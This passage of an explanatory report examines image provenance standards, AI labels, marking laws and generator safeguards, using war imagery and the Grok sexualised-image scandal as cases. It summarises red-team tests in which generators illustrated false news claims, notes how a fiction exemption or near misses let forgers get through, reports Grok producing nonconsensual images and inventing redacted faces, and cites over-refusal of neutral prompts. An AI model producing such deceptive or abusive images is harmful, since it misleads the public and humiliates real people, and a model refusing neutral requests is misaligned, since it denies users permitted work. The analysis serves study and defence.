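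Secure capture also protects only people who already have it, and a passer-by who films an air strike will use whatever app is on their phone. Alimardani and Rigot therefore want companies to build provenance into cameras and editing software by default, and platforms to stop stripping it from uploaded files. That would shift much of the work from witnesses to manufacturers. Until built-in provenance is universal, demanding signed pictures would count against people with older phones and people who turned the feature off out of fear.

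Some evidence doesn't depend on photographs. The Human Rights Activists News Agency has compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown in Iran that includes names. Investigators can compare the names in such a record with hospital records and burial places, even where nobody dared to take photographs. They still need relatives to come forward, which in Iran can be as dangerous as taking a photograph.

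## Content Credentials and labels on images

Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have begun to add provenance records to ordinary picture files. Most follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. A Content Credential is a signed provenance record that follows this standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, likens it to a nutrition label that can list who made a picture, when, and with which tools.

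Some people at the BBC saw a clear need for signatures in April 2022, when a video with the BBC's logo and watermark blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a railway station in the Donbas. IBC reports that the video was fake and that the BBC could do little except post denials. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a logo, which anyone can copy.

### How a Content Credential works

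When a camera saves a picture, its software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same hash. The camera puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements such as the time, place and camera model.

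The camera then signs the manifest with a private key, a long secret number needed to make a valid signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check should fail if someone has changed the picture or the statements since the signing.

A public key is only a number, so the person checking also needs to know whose it is. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to a particular product, such as a camera or an editing program. C2PA vets products and keeps a list of the certificates it trusts. A newspaper or broadcaster can add its own name with a second signature and certificate. IPTC lists organisations it has confirmed as news publishers, but doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

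When an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed manifest to the original one, as DW explains. The file then carries a history of its edits.

To check the picture, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signatures and certificates, then lists what the signers stated. In a presentation for IPTC, Quinn (2025) said the aim is for websites and browsers to alert readers when the hashes don't match. The software can report that an image generator made a picture only if the generator attached a record of this, because the software doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI.

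### One photograph from camera to screenshot

Suppose a news agency photographer takes a picture of an apartment block burning after an air raid. The camera signs the time, the place and the image's hash, so the file on its memory card has a complete record.

At the agency, an editor crops the picture, brightens it and writes a caption. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that such routine edits change the file's fingerprint but not the facts of the scene. The agency's software therefore has to record each edit and sign the result. If one program in the chain doesn't support the standard, the record breaks there. Kodera (2026), who covered a Tokyo conference on provenance for the Japanese site ITmedia, notes that the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit video still lack support. Sony and Reuters are trying to close this gap. Priestley (2026), in *Sony, Reuters partner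 on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*, describes their system, which carries the record through editing, packaging and distribution.

The agency may also want to hide where the photographer was standing. According to The Phoblographer, conflict photographers have security reasons not to share such details. The standard allows a publisher to remove sensitive details from the record, but many tools don't yet do this well. IPTC therefore recommends deleting the whole record at publication and signing a new one with only what the publisher is willing to vouch for.

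This protects the photographer, but the published copy no longer has the camera's signature. Readers have to take the agency's word that a camera took the picture, much as they did when Reuters distributed Adnan Hajj's photographs of Beirut. The agency can keep the original file and produce it in a dispute, so the signature is still useful to editors and investigators.

Next, a newspaper puts the picture on its website, which makes several copies for different screens. Each copy is a new file with a new hash, so the newspaper has to sign every one. Its publishing system or delivery network may also strip the record unless someone configures it not to. If all this works, a reader can see who published the picture and what edits the publisher disclosed.

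Then the reader takes a screenshot. The phone makes a new file that contains the visible picture but no credential, and perhaps no caption. When the reader posts it, somebody else can claim it shows a different city in a different war. The credential is lost as easily as the notice that Hurley's raid was a composite. IPTC says the designers made credentials removable on purpose, because many tools have legitimate reasons to delete them.

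### What a watermark adds

A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. An image generator adds it by making changes across the pixels that are too small for people to notice, and a detector from the same company looks for the pattern. Watermarks can survive cropping, changes of colour and screenshots. Google's SynthID watermark, for example, survived in the satellite picture that the *Tehran Times* posted on X.

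Watermark checks are less certain than signature checks. A hash either matches or doesn't, but watermark detection is statistical, so a detector misses some marks and sometimes reports one that isn't there. Most companies keep their methods secret because people who understand a watermark can learn to remove it. Each detector therefore recognises only its own kind of mark, and a thorough check may require several companies' systems. OpenAI's announcement that it will use SynthID as well as Content Credentials eases this problem a little.

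The bigger gap is that a missing watermark is very little help in judging whether a picture is real. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that forgers can remove or weaken watermarks, and that many images come from systems that never add them. A detected watermark is still good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's generator.

Publishers can also use a watermark to recover a lost credential. The agency could hide an identifying number in the picture of the burning building and store a copy of the manifest in an online registry. Someone with the right software could then read the number from a screenshot and look up the manifest. A registry can also match a picture without hiding anything in it, by using a fingerprint based on how the picture looks instead of its exact data. Either method can match the wrong picture, so IPTC suggests storing a small copy of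 the original for comparison. Both methods depend on the agency paying for the registry and readers choosing to check it.

### What a valid signature vouches for

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since it was signed. It does not show that the scene is real or that the caption is true. IPTC states this limit plainly, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, complain that some promoters of Content Credentials have made it unclear.

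Three signed pictures of the same burning building could come from a news agency, the army that bombed the city and an unknown phone, and checking software could find all three signatures valid. To decide what to believe, a viewer would still need to know the agency's record for accuracy, the army's reasons to lie and something about the phone's owner.

A publisher can also sign a caption, including a false one. If the French magazine that used Castle's photograph of a training exercise to show the battle of Passchendaele had signed its caption, the signature would have been valid even though the caption was false. The signature would still have been useful later, because the magazine could not have blamed someone else for the words. Signatures make publishers easier to hold responsible, which matters most to publishers with a reputation to lose.

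Content Credentials can also reveal harmless editing before it causes a scandal. If the Princess of Wales had edited her 2024 family photograph with software that recorded the changes, news agencies could have seen the record and asked for the original before distributing the photograph.

### What a missing credential shows

IPTC hopes that people will one day treat a missing credential as a warning. That warning would be stronger if more genuine pictures had credentials.

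As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 genuine images and 1,000 fakes, and that 5 per cent of the genuine images and 1 per cent of the fakes have a credential recording that a camera took them. That leaves 950 genuine images and 990 fakes without one. Fakes make up 51 per cent of these, compared with 50 per cent of all the images, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the absence of a credential.

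Now suppose that 90 per cent of the 1,000 genuine images have a credential. That leaves 100 genuine images unsigned, along with the same 990 fakes, so 990 of the 1,090 unsigned images, or 91 per cent, are fake.

| Genuine images with a credential | Chance that an unsigned image is fake, if half of all images are fake | Chance that an unsigned image is fake, if one image in ten is fake | Genuine images rejected out of 1,000, if viewers reject everything unsigned |
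|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 10% | 950 |
| 20% | 55% | 12% | 800 |
| 90% | 91% | 52% | 100 |

The third column shows why wide adoption may not be enough. If one picture in ten is fake and 90 per cent of genuine pictures have credentials, an unsigned picture is still almost as likely to be genuine as fake.

Genuine pictures without credentials also won't come from a random selection of people. Suppose 90 per cent of genuine images worldwide have a credential, but only 20 per cent of those from a town under bombardment do, because people there may have old phones or good reason to turn the feature off. If half of all pictures are fake and no fakes have credentials, an unsigned picture from the town has a 56 per cent chance of being fake. A viewer who relies on the worldwide figure would estimate 91 per cent and reject pictures from many honest witnesses, who already carry much of the burden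 of proof.

For people in danger, IPTC proposes that a news organisation confirm their identity privately and sign the picture in its own name. It quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". This could work well for a witness who can reach a newsroom, but pictures posted directly from a bombed town would remain unsigned.

Finding a credential is more informative than not finding one, even when few pictures have them. In the first example, 50 genuine images and 10 fakes have credentials, so a picture with a credential has an 83 per cent chance of being genuine. It therefore makes sense to place some trust in pictures with credentials now, without treating the rest as suspect. But the example assumes that only 1 per cent of fakes get a credential, and forgers will try harder to get them as viewers come to rely on them.

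### Thirty years of signing cameras

Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed a "trustworthy digital camera" in 1993. Each camera would hold a private key in a secure chip and sign a hash of every picture, so anyone with the public key could detect later changes. Today's signing cameras use the same basic idea.

Canon and Nikon later sold systems to prove that photographs from their cameras were unaltered. DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?* reports that ElcomSoft, a Russian security company, announced in December 2010 that it had defeated Canon's system. In 2011 it also defeated Nikon's, and published ridiculous pictures that still passed the check.

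Nikon had trouble again after it adopted Content Credentials, when Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in 2025. Revocation is the usual remedy when someone can misuse a key, but it works only if the verification software checks for it. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested the fake with two approved checkers. One reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

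Revoking a certificate can also cast doubt on unaltered pictures that depend on it, just as Hajj's two fakes led Reuters to withdraw his genuine photographs.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence yet. They found that some checkers failed to detect changes to a picture's recorded date or place, which weakens the main way signed records can counter false captions. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and one later version of the standard include some of the changes they suggested, but they say the April 2026 version addressed none of their concerns.

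IPTC is more confident. It says that C2PA has dealt with problems in early versions and uses the same kind of cryptography that protects internet banking. The researchers agree that the cryptography is sound, but they object to how the standard and the approved products use it. Their tests with real files are better evidence on that point than IPTC's general assurance.

Old credentials can also stop working. An image signed by an Arizona state office passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are part of the reason. Investigators needed Castle's negatives after half a century and Gardner's photographs after more than a century. For signatures to help historians in the same way, archives will need to keep them verifiable for at least as long.

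### Who signs pictures now

CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reported in July that Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, had launched a trial version of Content Credentials on its website. Suspilne began with photographs and plans to add sound and video. Readers can open a small "cr" mark beside a picture to see who published it and what changed. According to Suspilne, the BBC's international charity paid for two cameras that digitally sign their pictures, and SSL.com supplied the certificates for free.

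One of Suspilne's developers says readers should not have to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image. The mark can help someone who already trusts Suspilne spot an impostor, which is what the BBC needed in 2022. It is less useful to someone who thinks Suspilne is a mouthpiece for the Ukrainian government. Two cameras cannot cover a war, so for pictures from other cameras readers will depend on the checks Suspilne's editors make before signing.

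The British government announced its own trial on 6 October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says that people can use a free Adobe tool to check whether a picture came from an official channel and whether someone edited it or used AI. This could quickly expose a forged government announcement, but it puts most of the work on the reader, who has to become suspicious, find the tool and still decide whether to believe the government.

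Many companies that make cameras and phones now support credentials, but they use them for different purposes. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have sold cameras that can sign pictures, and Google has added support to its Pixel phones. Samsung uses credentials on the Galaxy S25 to mark pictures edited with AI. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach them to generated images. A reader has to open the record to tell whether a picture with the "cr" mark came from a camera or an image generator.

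Apple has taken a different approach with the iPhone 18 Pro. In a special mode, the sensor signs its data as it takes the picture, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). Apple's servers turn this data into a reference image, which the phone can show beside the edited photograph. An investigator could compare the two to find edits.

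PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* reports that Apple's system did not appear to use the C2PA standard in a pre-launch test version. If that is still true, newsrooms will need at least two kinds of check.

The certificate a publisher uses to sign its content costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and fitting the system into a newsroom usually costs more than the certificate. France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcasts. Large publishers can manage this, but a freelance photographer or a small local paper may struggle.

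### What platforms show their users

A credential helps readers only if they can see it. IPTC says that most software doesn't show credentials by default, so readers usually need a browser extension or a separate checking site. LinkedIn displays the "cr" mark but removes the record from its copy of the picture, so users who download the picture can't check the record. TikTok reads the credentials in uploaded files and labels files whose credentials show that an image generator made them.

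Two independent tests in 2025 suggest that platforms often fail to pass the information on. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credential to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about where it came from, in a description that they had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted just over 500 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them.

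These tests covered labels on generated material, so they don't measure how often platforms preserve a news photographer's signature. They also took place before the EU and California began to require companies to mark AI-generated images. But they show that a well-made record can disappear where most people would see the picture, and the photographer and the agency can't control this even if they do everything correctly.

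Most platforms also ask users to label realistic AI-generated material they post, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). This leaves much of the labeling to the people who post fakes, including those who want to deceive.

### How labels change what people believe

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels help people judge claims. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU social media posts, each with a picture and a caption. Half the pictures were AI-generated and half were made by people, and both kinds appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, the researchers mislabeled the pictures in one in three posts.

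The labels helped participants reject false claims that had AI images, raising the share correctly rejected from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But participants who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled, human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI illustrations. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels.

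Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They kept relying on the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong. The labels described how a picture was made, but participants used them to judge what had happened.

This side effect could be harmful in wartime. By a rough calculation from the published results, labels made people about 3 percentage points more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. They reduced belief in false claims with AI images by about the same amount. In the Israeli Internet Association's count for June 2025, genuine material with a false description outnumbered AI content by more than three to one. If labels had the same effects in that war, they would have created more false beliefs than they prevented. The experiment did not test labels in a war, and people may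 behave differently in a real feed, but the risk is large enough to test before platforms add many more labels.

Earlier research on warnings suggests the same. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises a study in which warnings on some items made the unmarked ones more credible, even after the researchers had explained how they chose which items to mark. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. People who follow a war on social media nearly always see a mix of human-made and AI-generated content.

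Labels that authenticate genuine pictures, by contrast, can raise trust in the news organisation that publishes them. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Some previews had no credential, some had only a logo, and others gave details such as the source, date, place and edits. On a seven-point scale, the logo raised trust in the news organisation by 0.13 points and the fullest label raised it by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference.

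More detail therefore led to more trust, but participants could not check the details. The researchers were testing a design, so they had invented some details to fill gaps and used the same placeholder text about edits throughout, which they explained to participants afterwards. The result suggests that people may trust a credential because it looks thorough. Participants were also rating the whole news organisation, and a record of how someone handled one picture is little evidence of the accuracy of its other reporting.

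Trust rose slightly more for news organisations that people had initially distrusted. That could help a good but little-known local paper, or a propaganda outlet with valid signatures. The researchers used only articles about finance and the economy to avoid strong political reactions, so readers may respond differently to pictures from Gaza or Iran.

Trattner and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which provenance labels helped social media users recognise misleading content but lowered their trust in credible sources. The findings may disagree partly because the settings differ. A complete label below a newspaper's picture reassures readers, while a feed full of labels may remind them how often pictures are misleading.

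### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also tell viewers that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market. An EU code of practice recommends both a signed record and a watermark. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

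The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that builds a generator for its own propaganda therefore has no duty under the Act to mark the pictures. The Act also doesn't require private individuals to disclose a fake they post for non-professional reasons, although the company that provided the generator should have marked it.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Their duties began on 2 August 2026, under amendments passed in 2025. They must embed a hidden disclosure of the company, the system and the time in each picture, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a picture. Starting on 1 January 2027, the amendments also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and forbid them from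 knowingly stripping it. That rule directly addresses the failures that *The Washington Post* and Indicator found.

In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) says that companies have begun adding credentials to some AI output in response to laws that require image generators to mark what they produce. He works for Truepic, which sells image authentication, but he concedes that forgers can use generators that leave no mark. He also considers false dates and locations a major problem. The marking laws do not cover genuine footage with a false caption.

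California will also regulate cameras and phones first produced for sale there from 1 January 2028. As far as technically feasible, these devices must by default record their maker, model and the time in each picture, and users must be able to turn the feature off. The rule doesn't cover older phones, which people will keep using, and their pictures will still lack a credential.

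## Controls on image generators

Marking laws apply once a generator has produced a picture, but the company running the generator can also refuse to produce it. The second step of the argument from cheap forgery is that such refusals are useless, because a forger can always turn to a model without limits. In tests, leading companies often fail to refuse requests for false news pictures, so it is hard to say how much refusals could achieve in a war. The best evidence comes from a different harm, the sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok in the winter of 2025–26.

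### What a company can see

The firms that sold Frank Hurley his plates and paper never saw what he did with them. Raines & Co of Ealing was the closest thing in his day to a hosted image generator, because its staff handled the negatives when they printed giant composites. They could have refused the work, but their customer was a government office.

A company that hosts an image model receives every request on its own servers, where software can check the wording and reject the request before the model starts. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes this check as the usual method. A second filter can examine the finished picture. The company can then mark the file, log who asked for it, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, note that xAI, which makes Grok, also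 has an identifier for individual requests so that it can trace abuse by people who reach the model through other software.

A company that hosts an image generator can also withdraw it entirely, which no paper manufacturer could have done with the supplies in Hurley's darkroom. In July 2026 Google added an experimental image generator to Google Earth and removed it within a day, after misleading reconstructions spread from a map that people trust.

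The same power lets a company, or the government behind it, decide which real events people can generate pictures of. In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked two generators for photographs of 41 Ukrainian towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO (*Generic visuality of war?*, 2025). Midjourney, an American model, produced a picture every time, even of NATO attacks that never happened. Kandinsky, from Russia's largely state-owned Sber bank, produced one for 51 per cent of the requests. It blocked every request for a Russian attack but produced some pictures of NATO attacks, and it did not accept the word "Ukraine". The filter was erratic, since it also blocked some pictures of Russian "liberation", but it protected the Russian army's image much as Kitchener's ban on cameras protected the British army's.

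### How often generators refuse

Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 30 false claims that had spread online in October and November 2025, five of them about conflict in the Middle East, and turned each into a short prompt. The model produced a convincing image for all 30 on the first attempt. For a claim that Israel had threatened to kill two American commentators, it produced an image of a fake news broadcast and added a real presenter whom the prompt had not mentioned.

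Thirty prompts is a small sample, and the testers chose claims that are easy to illustrate. But companies' controls clearly differ. In February 2026 NewsGuard asked three generators to show the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, including Benjamin Netanyahu and Emmanuel Macron. Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', says study* reports that Grok Imagine made convincing fakes in seconds. According to DW, Gemini hesitated and only ChatGPT refused.

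Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *False Claims, Credible Images*. They wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, and wrote prompts for each in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a phone alert or a documentary photograph. They gave the resulting 10,000 prompts to four hosted generators. An AI judge scored how fully each picture conveyed the false claim, and only the top score of five counted as a success.

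| Generator | Documentary photographs, all subjects | Military claims, all formats | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 24% | 78% | 77% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 18% | 50% | 56% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 23% | 76% | 73% |

Ye and colleagues take the low rates for documentary photographs as a sign of stronger safeguards, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A newspaper page can state the false claim in its headline, whereas a photograph has to convey it without words. The photographs from the three lower-scoring models averaged about four marks out of five, so many of the failures were probably near misses rather than refusals. A forger can still use a near miss by putting the rest of the false claim in the caption.

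When the researchers asked about the claims directly, the two models from OpenAI and Google labelled every claim false, but they still illustrated most of them. An added instruction to check the claim first and refuse if it was false blocked or spoiled 93 per cent of attempts with Google's model, but only 36 per cent with Grok. This would help more with old, settled falsehoods than with a missile strike said to have happened an hour ago, which the model has no way to check. The instruction also exempts fiction, so a forger could say that the picture was for a film.

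Stricter filters also block some harmless requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT Image 2. The rejected prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to show the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. A teacher in Tehran might therefore be refused such a picture by the same company whose generator would illustrate a false claim about the Middle East.

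### Models that anyone can run

None of these checks bind someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The request never passes through a company's servers, so no one else sees it, and the user can remove any filter that came with the software. Wu and colleagues list several such models available in October 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 and Ideogram 4.0. Some have licences that restrict their use, but these are unlikely to deter a propagandist. Once the user has a suitable graphics processor and has worked through the installation, each further picture costs only the electricity.

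How far these models trail hosted ones in image quality is difficult to judge. Wu and colleagues compare the features that companies advertise, and point out that claims about reliability would need a shared test. The open models are not behind on some features. Qwen-Image 2.1 can work from up to ten reference pictures, while Alibaba's newer hosted model, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, takes at most three. Any gap in quality may matter little for war pictures, because people shared generated pictures of mourners in Minab even though some of the mourners had impossible limbs.

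Because open-weight models are available, controls on image generators can't stop every forger, but many forgers don't use those models. The satellite picture that the *Tehran Times* posted carried Google's watermark, and some of the fake pictures of captured American soldiers still had the Gemini logo in the corner. A state-linked newspaper could surely have found someone to install an open model, but apparently it didn't. Pictures with a company's mark are the easiest to trace, so these examples exaggerate how common hosted models are among forgers. They do show that some people who could evade the controls use hosted models for convenience, and that a company could have refused their requests.

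Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Google could take its generator out of Google Earth in a day, but Alibaba has no way to delete the copies of Qwen-Image 2.1 already on other people's computers.

### How copiers learned to refuse money

Manufacturers have put limits on a cheap copying technology before. In the 1990s, colour copiers, scanners, home printers and Photoshop let amateurs make passable banknotes without engraving a plate. Central banks responded by changing the notes and persuading manufacturers to make machines that would not copy banknotes.

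Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings, often disguised as part of the design. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a colour copier detected these rings and blocked copying of anything that had them. A group of central banks developed a separate detector and supplied it to makers of printers and software. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS, which shows a warning when a user tries to open a good scan of a banknote. Many colour laser printers also print a grid of tiny yellow dots on each page that can reveal the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

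Users soon found ways round Photoshop's check for banknotes, and older versions and free programs didn't have it. It is hard to know how many counterfeits the detectors prevented, because central banks were adding holograms and colour-changing ink in the same years. But a casual counterfeiter now has to get past the software, the copier, the ink and a suspicious cashier, and will usually fail at one of them. Professionals can still get past them all.

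Three conditions made this possible. The detector had a fixed target, since all twenty-euro notes in a series look the same and the bank that designs them can include a signal for machines to detect. Fairly few manufacturers made most of the copiers and the leading software, so the central banks knew whom to ask. And counterfeiting is a serious crime almost everywhere, which gave manufacturers a reason to cooperate and police a reason to follow the yellow dots.

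War scenes have no standard mark, like the five rings on many banknotes, that a generator could detect and refuse to reproduce. A generator that refused to depict any burning building would be useless to film-makers, novelists and people who train fire crews. The number of companies is less of an obstacle because a handful run the most popular generators, although each open-weight release reduces their control. Laws vary between countries. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained a man for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label. A law like that punishes the false claim whatever tool produced it, but the Iranian government could use the same law against someone with a real photograph of blood on a pavement.

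Sexual images are easier to filter. Nudity looks much the same in real and fake pictures, so software can detect it without checking whether the scene took place.

### Grok's images of real people

On 23 and 24 December 2025 X added a button that let users edit any picture with Grok, including pictures of other people. Users could also ask the @Grok account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly in the same conversation. Within days people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites this estimate without endorsing it in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*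 (2026).

The pictures @Grok posted humiliated the women in them without needing to deceive anybody. Every reader could see where the pictures came from, and a signed provenance record would have added nothing to that. Checking a picture afterwards could not help the woman in it, and removing it came too late if her colleagues had already seen it. The most useful protection was therefore to stop Grok from making the picture.

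X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. The regulator gives the dates of the restrictions that followed:

- On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from producing sexualised images of identifiable people. It also limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January it extended the block to the version of Grok inside X and to Grok's own app and website. In a statement that DW quotes, X said it would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X, but only in places where this is illegal.
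- By June xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing, and barred people who don't pay from the main image section of Grok's own app and website.

The first restrictions had a visible effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the @Grok images in a sample of 20,000 from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent. The limit to subscribers would have reduced the number of images, but it would not have lowered this share so sharply unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from other users. The block on prompts therefore probably caused much of the drop, though public outrage may also have deterred some users.

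The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, but AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that simple, direct requests had been enough. If so, Grok's safeguards were so weak that users didn't need to evade them, and the episode provides little evidence of how well determined users can defeat a strong filter.

The restrictions worked less well away from public view. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app still made much more explicit pictures than @Grok. Euronews (2026) reported a week after the 14 January announcement that users could still produce sexualised images. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) recounts a February Reuters report that Grok, when prompted privately, had still produced humiliating pictures of real people, even after warnings that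 the subjects had not consented. A filter for bare skin also did not stop other abuses. Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries* describes users asking Grok to uncover the blacked-out faces of children and young women in photographs connected with Epstein. The investigative group Bellingcat counted 31 such requests in a week, and Grok invented a face in response to 27 of them.

Later reports are more favourable to the filters. In June, researchers told WIRED that requests to undress real people in pictures seemed to succeed less often and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users were complaining about the change on Reddit and deepfake forums, which suggests the filters were not easy to avoid. But explicit fakes of famous women were still on Grok's site.

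X told the Canadian regulator that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The regulator objected that the baseline was unknown and that xAI had supplied no figures for its own app and website. On 11 June it concluded that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective. They had declined its recommendation to suspend the image generator until they could do so. The regulator also criticised them for taking more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions and for rating the risk of unwanted sexual images as low before the scandal.

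Logs also helped X suspend repeat offenders and report some to the police. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* examined posts from 7 January and found that a few users were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. It also identified at least a partial location for 20 of the worst accounts. The centre argues that even basic safeguards work, because abuse of ChatGPT and Nano Banana had been far less visible. That comparison makes the other companies look somewhat better than they should, since their products don't post pictures into a public conversation where researchers can count them.

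An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing one, which already required large platforms to deal with such risks. Either rule is easier to enforce against a company that regulators can locate and fine than against someone running an open-weight model at home.

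### Where should the defence be?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that people expect too much of safeguards inside models. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, starts with the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives, so the model could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

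They conclude that harm usually depends on context that a model lacks, so the main defences must be where criminals use the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A company that relies on the model's judgment will mistakenly help some criminals and turn away honest users.

The argument applies well to war photographs. A request for a picture of a smoking street in Haifa is innocent if the picture is for a novel, and the deception begins when someone posts it as news. Narayanan and Kapoor add that true but misleading information can do more harm than false information. Genuine war footage with a false caption misleads in this way, and controls on image generators cannot prevent it because the footage already exists.

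The case for moving the safety burden from generation to provenance is weaker when the request itself contains the false claim, as when someone asks for a newspaper page announcing a surrender that never happened. In Ye and colleagues' test, GPT-Image-2 still fully conveyed the false claim in 92 per cent of newspaper pages, while Google's Nano Banana 2 did so in only about a third.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, whatever the context. They first made the same exception for intimate images of adults, then corrected themselves because a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think refusing all nudes is a reasonable tradeoff, while refusing all emails would not be. They also cite research they did with others, which found that open models add substantially to the risk of nonconsensual intimate images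 but little to the risk of one kind of hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important concession is that a company hosting a model can review logs of hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with a disinformation campaign that has already appeared. That is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the fear of prosecution may deter some people. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. In 2024 they noted that companies had published almost nothing to show how well such monitoring works.

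The strongest reply is that a model's lack of context doesn't rule out request filters, account limits or logs, because these belong to the service around the model. The service can detect whether a user has uploaded a stranger's photograph, named a real city or requested forty images of burning towers in one evening. Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on models is not useless, the two sides differ mostly over how much effort to put into protections at each level.

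Downstream defences also leave fact-checkers, platforms and viewers to deal with each fake after it appears. With Grok's images, the harm had already been done by then. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this burden and think that developers, who profit from the tools, have a moral responsibility to bear some of it.

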